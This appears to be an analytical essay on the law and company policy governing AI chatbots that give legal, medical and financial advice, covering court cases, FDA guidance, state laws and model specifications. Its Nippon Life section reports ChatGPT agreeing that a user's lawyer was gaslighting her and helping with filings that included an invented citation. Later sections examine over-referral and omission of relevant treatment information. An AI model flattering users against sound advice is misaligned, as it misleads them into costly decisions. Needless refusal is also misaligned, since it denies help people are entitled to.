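Judge Lewis Kaplan upheld the rules in March 2026, in a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints at length. Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, including its advice on when to tick each box, but it could not tell an individual defendant which boxes to tick. Much the same distinction separated Lowe's newsletter from the telephone hotline. Kaplan reasoned that people are most likely to rely on bad advice, and to suffer from it, when it concerns their own case.

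Upsolve's volunteers would have told every client that they were not lawyers, according to a think tank's brief supporting Upsolve, *Brief of the Manhattan Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (Shapiro, 2026). This disclaimer did not make the advice lawful. Clients would also have signed a user agreement, which Kaplan listed among the features of an "organized setting" where the state's interest was particularly strong. Such paperwork can make help look more like a professional service.

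On 30 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's appeal from the Second Circuit's ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). The next day it decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) reports that the justices voted eight to one to apply strict scrutiny to the ban as it affected talk therapy by a licensed counsellor. The case continues because Upsolve has appealed against Kaplan's decision. Upsolve argues that *Chiles* undermines the precedent behind the Second Circuit's ruling, and Shapiro's brief of June 2026 supports that argument.

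Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect other professions. Upsolve still has the harder case, because New York forbids unlicensed legal advice whatever the advice recommends. Colorado's law restricted one side of an argument, which the Supreme Court found to be viewpoint discrimination. If Upsolve wins, AI companies will have a much stronger free-speech defence for tailored legal answers, though a court would first have to accept that a chatbot's output is the company's speech.

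A New Yorker facing a debt case can photograph the form, give it to ChatGPT and ask which boxes to tick. The answer would be as specific to that person's case as Udo-Okon's advice, and New York's definition has no obvious exemption for it.

### DoNotPay and the claim to be a lawyer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used US consumer protection law, not licensing law, to act against DoNotPay, which sold online subscriptions to an AI service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2025), the company never tested whether its documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and did not hire or retain lawyers to check them. The FTC also said the company falsely or misleadingly claimed that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only an email address.

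The FTC commissioners approved the final order 5–0 on 16 January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer without enough evidence to support the claim. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

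Like Wealthfront, DoNotPay got into trouble for what it promised. The order doesn't stop it from drafting letters or giving advice, and it could even claim its software is as good as a lawyer if it proved that. A company that promises less is much safer from this kind of case. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT does not replace a professional has real legal value to the company, at least while its marketing is consistent with it, but the statement doesn't change the advice users get.

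### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life's lawsuit uses licensing law. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the insurer for ending her disability payments. She settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims in return for a payment. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer reminded her that she had signed a release. According to Nippon Life, she then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had been gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he had.

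She dismissed her lawyers and represented herself. Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, asking for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Legal.io's *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT helped her prepare 21 motions, a subpoena, eight notices and statements, and then a second lawsuit, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. At least one of the citations in her filings was invented.

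The complaint alleges that OpenAI practised law without a licence, interfered with a contract, and helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process. Interfering with a contract requires knowing about the contract and intending to get someone to break it. Abusing the legal process means using the court for a purpose it was not designed for.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argues that a system that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, that a company is responsible for its tools, and that OpenAI knew about these conversations because it monitors chats. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026,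 and Nippon Life opposed the motion (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026).

Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting "to have its cake and eat it too", because it praises ChatGPT for helping people who represent themselves and also describes it as a word predictor. These positions are compatible, since a book of legal forms is also useful without understanding the law. But OpenAI's difficulty is that ChatGPT, unlike a book, can read a client's letters and tell her that her lawyer is wrong. OpenAI's argument on intent seems strong, because automated monitoring is weak evidence that anyone at the company knew about one woman's settlement. Nippon Life has also cited OpenAI's report on a hacking incident, which describes AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, but that report concerns a different system doing a different task.

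The licensing claim does not obviously depend on intent, so it could survive if the others fail. Kalish says the case would be easy if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help. However, Nippon Life sued under a statute from the 1800s about unlicensed persons, rather than a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. A win for OpenAI would therefore leave open whether the 1917 law applies to chatbots.

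The suit is also odd because Dela Torre's opponent, the insurer Nippon Life, brought it. Licensing is mainly meant to protect the person who gets the advice, and Dela Torre has reason to complain too, since she spent a year on filings that her lawyer could have told her were hopeless. If Nippon Life wins, it will get the money.

### Practising medicine

US state laws define the practice of medicine broadly. New York's definition covers diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. Read literally, it would cover a neighbour who says your rash is eczema. California exempts emergency help and family remedies, and in practice authorities mostly pursue people who treat patients for money or pose as doctors. Britain relies more on protecting the title. It is an offence there to pretend to be a registered doctor, but not to tell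 someone what you think is wrong with them.

If an assistant tells a man with diabetes that his vomiting and strange breathing suggest ketoacidosis, it has made something very like a diagnosis. Adding "go to the emergency department" does not change that, because doctors refer patients too. But the statutes are about persons, and they leave unclear who is practising medicine when software produces the diagnosis. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, describe medical chatbots as operating in a regulatory grey area.

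Medicine, unlike law, has a way to approve a product. A company cannot get a medical licence for its software, but it can show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, that the software works for a stated purpose. This process suits a program that looks for one eye disease in photographs, but it works poorly for a general-purpose assistant because the company would have to define and test every medical purpose people might use it for.

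### When software is a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The intended use is the purpose the company gives the product, which the FDA judges from the product's labels and advertising, how it works and how the company sells it. As Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) explains, the underlying technology does not determine whether a product is a device, so a simple calculator can be one and a very capable language model may not be.

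Congress exempted some software in 2016. The FDA's revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (6 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets that exemption. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* sets out the conditions. Software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify. Other software must work with medical information, support or give recommendations to a healthcare professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

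Software for patients cannot meet these conditions, because its user is not a healthcare professional. The exemption relies on a doctor to check the software's suggestions. If a program suggests food poisoning, a doctor can notice that the patient has diabetes and overrule it. The patient with the "sugar problem" might not, even if the program explained its reasoning clearly. Doctors over-rely on software too, so their check is imperfect, but a patient at home has no one to do it.

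Patient software that falls outside the exemption is a device only if it is intended for a medical use, and the FDA leaves many low-risk apps unregulated. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, calls decision support for patients "generally device territory".

On the same day, the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products, which are low-risk products that help people with things like sleep and exercise. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices and Clinical Decision Support Software* advises makers to keep their claims, marketing and user experience consistently about wellness, and to avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management. An app that displays "You slept five hours, so try an earlier bedtime" is well inside this category, but one that reads a blood test and displays "This looks like type 2 diabetes" is outside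 it, even if "not for diagnosis" appears on every screen.

The phrase "not for diagnosis" is evidence of what a company intends, but the rest of the product can contradict it. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP presented it as a wellness feature, but the FDA treated it as a medical device because estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. WHOOP's position has since improved because the FDA's 2026 wellness guidance is more permissive about such readings, not because WHOOP changed its wording.

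OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the day after the two guidance documents came out, and states that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. People can use it to understand test results or prepare for an appointment, which supports OpenAI's position, but it also takes in medical records and recommends how soon to see a doctor. The guidance does not explain how to weigh these facts. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented both documents as promoting innovation in AI, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither specifically mentions AI.

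### Laws written for chatbots

Some states no longer try to fit chatbots into the old definitions. The laws below target different things, which affects how much a disclaimer can help.

| Law | What it forbids | Is a disclaimer a defence? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Wording or features that imply a licensed human is giving the health advice | Not listed as one, but a clear notice may prevent the false impression | In force since January 2026 |
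| Illinois law on AI therapy | Offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | No | In force since August 2025 |
| New York chatbot bill (S7263) | Substantive advice that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it | No | Before the legislature in March 2026 |

California's law prohibits AI products from using wording that falsely implies their advice comes from a licensed health professional. It applies to companies that develop or deploy AI, and the boards that license health professionals enforce it. Each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation. An app called "Dr Anna" that writes as if from a clinic would be at risk, and a short notice in the footer might not protect it, because the law covers what the product's wording implies. An assistant that plainly identifies itself as AI can give the same medical advice without breaking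 this law.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make treatment decisions without them or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Because the Act regulates the service itself, a company that sells an "AI therapist" cannot comply by adding a disclaimer that it is not a real therapist.

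The Illinois act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A disclaimer could help a provider argue that its product is self-help, but the argument would be weak if the chatbot then took someone through a six-week course of treatment for depression. It is harder to say when a general-purpose assistant is offering therapy, since people talk to it about their feelings as well as unrelated subjects.

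New York's bill is the broadest of the three. It uses the existing criminal rules on unlicensed practice and would let users sue the provider for harm. A provider could not escape liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. Because New York defines legal practice as advice to particular clients, an assistant could still explain how debt cases work, but telling a defendant which boxes to tick would be risky. As with investments, cautious providers would probably refuse more than the law required.

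The bill would at least give the remedy to the right person. Someone in Dela Torre's position could sue over bad advice she had followed, whereas in Dela Torre's case her opponent sued over the advice.

### Protection, competition and unmet need

In the Upsolve ruling, Kaplan listed some of the risks that licensing is meant to reduce: an untrained adviser may cause a client to lose legal rights, ignore a conflict of interest, or encourage the client to mislead the court. If Nippon Life's account is accurate, Dela Torre's case supports his concern. Her lawyer told her an unwelcome truth at the risk of losing her as a client. ChatGPT sided with her, and it has no license that a regulator could suspend for doing so.

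A licence does not guarantee good work. Nippon Life cites *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of ChatGPT inventing citations, as evidence that the tool is unreliable. The lawyers who filed those citations were licensed. The judge was able to fine them $5,000, which gave other lawyers a reason to check their own citations.

Critics of licensing argue that lawyers benefit from keeping others out. The history supports both sides. Kalish describes how the Illinois Supreme Court praised licensing in 1841 as protection against the "unskillfulness of pretenders", while New Hampshire let any citizen over 21 practise law in 1842. Lawyers faced much stronger competition once corporations began doing legal work in the late 1800s, and Illinois banned corporate practice in 1917. A rule can protect both clients and lawyers' incomes, so its origins don't show whether it does more good than harm.

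What people do when they cannot get a lawyer matters more. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid across the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. *Upsolve v. James*, a brief from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that blanket bans suppress services that could help them. Many people are already turning to AI. Kalish cites two studies in which software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT appeared. Such software makes mistakes, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

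In an invented example, creditors sue 100 people for $3,000 each, and 30 of them have a good defence. If nobody responds, those 30 lose a total of $90,000 that they did not owe. A mediocre unlicensed adviser who finds only two-thirds of the good defences would save 20 people a total of $60,000. If the adviser also persuades the 70 people without a good defence to fight hopeless cases, at a cost of $200 each, they lose $14,000, and the group is still $46,000 better off than if nobody had responded. The New York default rates suggest that doing nothing is the realistic alternative for most such defendants.

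The same adviser can easily harm someone who already has a competent lawyer, as apparently happened to Dela Torre. The unlicensed practice rules make no distinction between her and a defendant who would otherwise default. Kaplan accepted that lighter training requirements might be enough for Upsolve's volunteers, but under intermediate scrutiny the choice belonged to New York. As a middle course, some states are running supervised trials of new legal services.

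Medicine has a similar gap between advice and access. In July 2025, Reis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 227 questions that patients had asked online. Of the 908 answers, 97% included a recommendation to see a professional, although the researchers judged a third of the questions suitable for self-care or a delayed appointment. Even if all the answers without a referral were about these milder problems, 91% of the answers about them would still have included one. Some sensibly recommended a doctor only if the symptoms got worse. But a survey cited by Reis and colleagues found that people without regular primary care were particularly likely to ask a chatbot, and many of them ask because they have no doctor to see.

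## Refuse, generalise or tailor: company rules and the arguments for each

Assistants send almost everyone to a doctor partly because companies train them to, and the companies could choose otherwise. An assistant asked a personal question about health, money or the law can refuse to answer, give general information or tailor its advice. Suppose a woman writes that she is 72, started a new blood pressure tablet on Monday and has felt dizzy on standing up since Wednesday, and asks what she should do.

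| Approach | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't give medical advice. Please speak to a doctor." |
| Generalise | "Dizziness on standing often comes from a brief drop in blood pressure. Dehydration, some medicines and heart problems can all cause it. Standing up slowly may help. See a doctor if it is severe or keeps happening." |
| Tailor | "Your new tablet is the most likely cause, because the dizziness began two days after you started it. Phone your pharmacist or doctor today and ask whether to change the dose. Until then, sit for a minute before you stand. If you faint, hit your head or get chest pain, call an ambulance." |

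All three replies mention a doctor, and a company could add "I am not a doctor" to any of them, but they differ in how much of her message they use. The general reply leaves her to work out that "some medicines" might include the tablet she started on Monday. The tailored reply gives her a reason to phone today and something to say on the call.

### The case for refusing

An assistant that wrongly describes a drug as harmless can mislead everyone who asks about the drug, while a doctor who makes the same mistake can mislead only her own patients. A second doctor might also catch the mistake, but asking the same assistant again will probably produce the same wrong answer.

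Refusals also happen at scale. Suppose a million people ask a question that the assistant would answer correctly 99% of the time. Refusing spares 10,000 people a wrong answer and denies 990,000 people a right one. Refusing is better only if a wrong answer does, on average, more than 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the assistant would be right only 75% of the time, the ratio falls to three. Even a ratio of 99 is believable for a question about how much of a heart drug to take, because a wrong dose can kill and a right answer may only save a phone call, but it is not believable for a question about a sore knee. The argument from scale therefore supports refusing some questions, but not whole subjects. A company can also correct an error for all its users at once, whereas a doctor may repeat one for an entire career.

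Another argument for refusing is that nobody is accountable for the assistant's advice. A patient can report a doctor, and a doctor who knows this has a reason to be careful. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn on companies that leave users to judge the output: "you basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice". He was criticising the removal of medical disclaimers, but his point applies equally to answers that have one, since a disclaimer also leaves users to judge the advice. Refusing solves this problem only if the person then consults somebody who is accountable.

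Many people can't consult a professional. A refusal does little harm to a woman who can reach her doctor by phone. If she has no doctor, it leaves her to use a search engine, ask a relative or wait and see what happens, and none of these is accountable either. This is the most serious objection to refusing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that AI should be "freely available" so that more people can benefit in areas like health. The company profits when people use its products, but the lack of access to doctors is real.

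### The case for general information

General information leaves the decision to the user. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is fairly protective of the user's choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning from the October 2026 revision that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. An assistant that tells a man to put £14,000 into shares assumes more about what he wants from the money than one that explains how shares and savings accounts differ.

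Respect for the user's judgement can also count against general answers. The woman with the tablet asked what to do, and withholding a recommendation in case she follows it treats her as unable to weigh advice. Adults regularly ask friends who are nurses for their opinions, and often ignore them. Under the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. Recommending an option and giving the reasons seems compatible with that.

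General information is also harder to get wrong, because it depends less on facts the user may have left out. But it isn't equally safe for everyone. Kempermann and her co-authors found that the same answers scored two points lower for highly vulnerable users. General information also leaves readers to work out what applies to them. In the FCA's experiment, people who understood the savings accounts still had trouble choosing the right one.

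A vague answer can also do harm by omission. In their mental health audit, Flathers and colleagues asked each model what it would recommend for a person with binge-eating disorder, describing the case as a clinician, a relative and the patient might. Only one drug, lisdexamfetamine, has FDA approval for the condition. The models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. Of the 41 models, 25 recommended it every time to the clinician and never to the patient.

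The models had information about the drug but usually left it out when the patient asked an open question. When the patient asked specifically about medication, the share of answers recommending it rose from 18% to 79%. Patients would therefore usually hear about the drug only if they already suspected that one might help. The omission may do little harm to someone who is about to see a doctor, since only a prescriber can provide the drug. It matters more to someone who has tried therapy without success and is wondering whether another appointment is worthwhile.

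### The case for tailoring

People who pay an adviser mostly pay for tailoring, because they could read the general rules for free. The woman with the £11,000 flat deposit could find many web pages explaining that shares beat savings accounts in the long run, but she needs someone to notice that she will need the money sooner than that. An assistant can offer tailored advice free, at any hour, to people who have never had an adviser.

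But tailoring to the wrong facts can be worse than not tailoring. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants ranked shares worse when their adviser had misunderstood them than when it knew nothing about them, and they couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one. Suppose the 72-year-old also takes ibuprofen every day and has noticed black stools. Her dizziness might then come from a bleeding ulcer, and the confident reply about her new tablet would draw her attention away from an emergency, while the general reply would leave several causes open.

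This is mainly an argument against tailoring too early. The assistant could have asked what else she takes and whether she has other symptoms. The models Hua and colleagues tested did ask before advising when given a short instruction to do so. Even after asking, the assistant cannot take her blood pressure or see that she looks pale. If the answer depends on something like that, it should say so and send her to someone who can check.

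Refusing is the hardest of the three approaches to defend as a general policy. OpenAI's rules for its models treated it as a mistake, at least in October 2025, though its rules for customers are different.

### OpenAI's rule for its customers

Before October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited people from using its services for activities that "may significantly impair the safety, well-being, or rights of others", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. One of its examples was giving tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional.

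From 29 October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited using the company's services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. A saved copy has a print date of 3 October, so the wording was public almost four weeks before it took effect. It attracted wide attention only afterwards, when people on X claimed that ChatGPT would stop giving legal and medical advice.

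Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied on 3 November that this was not a new change and that "Model behavior remains unchanged". He seems to have been right. The Decoder checked the policy's change log and found similar provisions in older versions, without the reference to licences. The law firm Baker Donelson also expected the tools to keep answering legal, medical and financial questions, and read the revision as an attempt to limit liability.

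The rule could change without affecting ChatGPT's answers because it binds OpenAI's customers rather than instructing the model. OpenAI does not break it when ChatGPT gives someone tailored advice. But the rule's wording helped cause the confusion. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her own tablets is using OpenAI's services, and the reply could easily count as the provision of tailored medical advice.

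OpenAI removed that ambiguity a year later. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The changelog has no entry between 29 October 2025 and 21 October 2026, so the new wording dates from the October 2026 update. Neither the changelog nor OpenAI's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), lists the advice clause among the changes. The closest listed change is that OpenAI "clarified" its requirements for high-stakes uses.

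The new wording changes the result in some cases and not in others. The table gives the most natural reading of this one clause.

| Case | October 2025 wording | November 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A woman asks ChatGPT about her own tablets | Unclear | Allowed |
| A New York pastor asks ChatGPT about a parishioner's debt case and passes on the advice | Apparently barred | Not obviously barred |
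| A company sells a chatbot that advises New York tenants on their own disputes, with no lawyer involved | Barred | Barred |
| The company sells the same chatbot in England | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The last two rows differ because the clause covers only advice that requires a licence, and ordinary legal advice in England does not. The clause would normally cover a chatbot that recommended particular funds to people in England, since that normally needs the FCA's authorisation. The hardest part of OpenAI's rule therefore depends on national law, under which it can be unclear when software needs a licence. OpenAI also warns that its policies do not replace legal requirements, and New York's licensing rules would still apply to the pastor.

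OpenAI also made the policy stricter in two ways. Customers may no longer state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials, a rule similar to California's ban on chatbots that pose as licensed health professionals. The older policy required human review of automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as law, medicine and finance, and the new one extends this to "actions", including transactions and submissions. A customer could not, for example, use OpenAI's models to file people's court papers automatically without human review.

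None of this restricts what ChatGPT may tell the woman with the tablet.

### Rules for the models themselves

Under the heading "Provide information without giving regulated advice", OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 directed models to inform users on legal, medical and financial matters without giving "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional".

OpenAI illustrated the rule with sample replies to two users. The first asks whether to buy shares in an invented company, Acme. A good reply declines to give direct advice, says that index funds suit most people better than individual shares, and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. A reply that only explains that the model is not a licensed adviser and lists what investing depends on breaks the rule. The second user gets dizzy on standing up. A good reply explains several possible causes and when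 to see a doctor, much like the general reply to the 72-year-old. Telling the user "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing) breaks the rule.

OpenAI had thus ruled out both refusing without further help and giving a definitive diagnosis. The tailored reply to the 72-year-old falls between the good and bad examples, because "the most likely cause" goes further than a list of possibilities but is not a definitive diagnosis. The user in OpenAI's example reported dizziness but gave no age or medicines, so the example does not show how far a model should tailor its answer to such facts.

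The rule had what OpenAI calls developer-level authority, which meant that a business building an app on OpenAI's models could switch it off but an ordinary user could not. One person in the JUSTICE survey told ChatGPT to act as a senior family law solicitor, but under this rule that should not have produced more definitive advice.

Models do not always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied with the company's specification 79% of the time on average, but less often with the rule on regulated advice. OpenAI's own test, reported in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), found better overall compliance in later models, with 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That test has 596 prompts for 225 parts of the specification, or fewer than three per part on average, which is too few to show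 how well a model follows any single rule.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant professional norms. This could lead models to tailor advice as easily as to avoid tailoring it, because doctors' professional norms include asking questions and then advising the individual patient. Mowshowitz, who compared the new text with the old, considers the two similar in philosophy and practice.

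Anthropic leans further towards tailoring. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 describes good advice as frank, tailored to the person's situation and based more on care than on defensive caution. It treats needless caveats and refusals as failures. It also lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. OpenAI's 2025 rule did not give users this option.

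Yet under Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy, a business that uses Claude to give consumers legal, medical or investment advice must have a qualified professional review the output first, and must disclose that it uses AI. Advice on general wellness, such as sleep or exercise, is exempt. A start-up that gave people the kind of frank medical advice the constitution recommends, without a doctor reviewing it, would break the policy.

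Companies have some reason to be stricter with customers than with themselves. They can test and monitor their own assistants, but have much less control over the thousands of apps that other people build. People are also more likely to rely on an app called "Ask a Lawyer" for legal advice than on a chatbot that writes poems and debugs code. Bloomberg Government also describes policies like these as one way that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect themselves from legal claims.

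In the terms that users accept, Google tells them not to rely on its AI services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice, and says that content on those subjects is for information only. Because this instruction is for users, it gives little guidance on how Gemini should answer. A user who followed it literally would have to ignore a correct warning from Gemini that her symptoms were an emergency.

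### Products that invite personal questions

The companies also tell people not to rely on answers to certain questions, yet sell or promote products for asking them. ChatGPT Health takes in users' medical records, which an assistant does not need to give general information. An assistant gives general information when it explains what a cholesterol test measures, but it tailors its answer when it tells a user what her own reading means given her age and medicines. OpenAI's terms then make her responsible if she relies on that answer.

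On 24 November 2026, four days after the new usage policy took effect, OpenAI released versions of its models configured for healthcare, which its *Changelog* lists for developers. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that they can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find. It also carries OpenAI's caveat that they "do not replace professional medical judgment". The release is consistent with the policy, since a developer could build a research tool for doctors or an app that explains published studies. But an app that tells patients what to do about their own symptoms may need a doctor's involvement. ChatGPT Health can recommend how soon a patient should seek care with no doctor involved in the recommendation.

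Financial products are moving the same way. In November 2025 OpenAI and Intuit, the maker of the tax program TurboTax, announced that Intuit's apps would work inside ChatGPT and could suggest credit cards and loans based on a person's own finances. An established financial company backs these suggestions, but lenders commonly pay for such referrals, and Mills worries about that kind of incentive.

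### What assistants say about themselves

Despite rules like these, assistants mostly don't tell people that they are not qualified. Sharma's team found a medical disclaimer in 0.97% of answers, while the audit by Flathers and colleagues found that 85% recommended a professional. These two figures, the best known, are compatible because Sharma's team did not count referrals. An answer that ended "see your doctor if this continues" would count towards the 85% but not the 0.97%.

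The newer audit's rate for statements of status, 11%, is the one to compare with Sharma's 0.97%. One of the 41 models, Qwen 3.5 Plus, produced about a fifth of those statements. The rate also varied by type of question and was highest, at 21%, for questions about medication.

The next table shows how some of the models in the newer audit answered people who described their own mental health problems.

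| Model | Recommended a professional | Said it was not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

OpenAI's October 2025 rule may explain part of the pattern for its own models. It called for a short disclaimer stating that the assistant is not a professional "and/or" recommending qualified help when appropriate. A referral alone was enough, and the good reply about dizziness included one without stating that the assistant was not a professional. A model that learned from that rule could drop this statement and still comply.

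Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users, because people then worry less about false medical advice. OpenAI says it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 in response to user feedback, to reduce unnecessary "caveats" that interrupt a conversation. That update can't have caused the low disclaimer rates for OpenAI's models, because the 2025 version of GPT-5 already included no statements of status in the audit, though it sent 96% of patients to a professional. People do find caveats annoying, so both explanations could be true.

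A referral that appears in every answer gives the user very little information. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a professional to almost every patient, yet two of the 19 cases were controls, one three weeks into ordinary grief for a spouse and one under everyday stress. A patient with first-episode schizophrenia needs a doctor far more urgently than either of them. If all three get the same referral, they have to judge the urgency from the rest of the answer.

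The models recommended a professional in 66% of answers to people who wrote like clinicians, compared with 95% of answers to patients and relatives. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 18% of answers to clinicians and 86% of answers to patients. Answers to clinicians were also more specific. Of the answers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine, 70 of 240 to clinicians gave a dose, compared with 4 of 265 to patients and relatives. The models had only the wording to indicate who was asking, which for clinicians was the clipped style of a medical chart and a question about "this patient". Anyone can write like that, and a patient who pastes in a hospital letter may do so by accident.

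## How far a disclaimer limits legal responsibility

Users who lose money or get hurt by following an assistant's advice usually have no ombudsman or licensing body to complain to, so they would have to sue. The effect of a disclaimer then depends on the type of claim, and on whether the disclaimer changes what a reader could reasonably believe or tries to take away the right to sue. It can decide an English negligence case, but may have very little effect under the EU's new product liability rules.

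### Negligent advice

The leading English case on careless advice concerned a bank reference. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was booking advertisements for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for them itself if Easipower could not. The agency asked Easipower's bankers, Heller & Partners, through its bank, whether Easipower was financially sound. Heller replied, free of charge and "without responsibility", that Easipower was good for its ordinary business. Easipower then failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

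In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, established that a careless adviser can owe compensation for purely financial loss even without a contract. The duty arises when the adviser takes on responsibility for the advice and the other person reasonably relies on it. Heller, a bank, still won because its letter disclaimed responsibility, so it had not taken any on. A free ChatGPT answer with a notice that it does not replace a professional looks a lot like Heller's letter.

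In 1977, Parliament passed the Unfair Contract Terms Act, which let a business exclude liability for financial loss caused by its negligence only if the exclusion was reasonable. The House of Lords applied that test in *Smith v. Eric Bush* (1989). Mrs Smith was buying a modest house and paid for the valuation her building society needed. The surveying firm reported that the house needed no essential repairs and disclaimed any responsibility to her. Its surveyor had seen that the lower chimney breasts had been removed, but did not check what supported the brickwork above. About eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof.

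The surveyors argued, as Heller had, that their disclaimer prevented any duty from arising. The Lords disagreed because the Act required them to ask whether a duty would have existed without the disclaimer, and then whether the disclaimer was reasonable. On reasonableness, Lord Griffiths considered whether the two sides had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could practically have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and who could better bear the loss. All four factors favoured Mrs Smith. Lord Griffiths left open whether the answer would be the same for an expensive house, whose buyer could easily afford a separate survey.

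Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the £11,000 flat deposit to put it in a share fund, and she loses £3,300. She could not negotiate the terms, and paying an adviser makes little sense for a sum that small, though she could have read free public guidance. The difficulty of the task depends on what went wrong, since nobody can reliably predict the market but the assistant could easily have asked when she needed the money. There is also the question of who should bear the loss. If 1,000 of a million subscribers each lost £3,300 this way, compensating them all would cost £3.30 per subscriber, though a provider could reply that most of its users pay nothing.

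She would first have to show that the provider owed her a duty, which is probably harder. Mrs Smith's surveyors inspected one house, knew she would probably rely on their report, and earned a fee she had paid. A company whose software answers questions on every subject can more plausibly say it took on no responsibility for a user's savings, and a statement of status supports that argument. Such a statement may also help the company in American malpractice claims. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that such a claim needs "some kind of a contract", and that OpenAI makes a contract harder to establish by saying it does not give legal advice.

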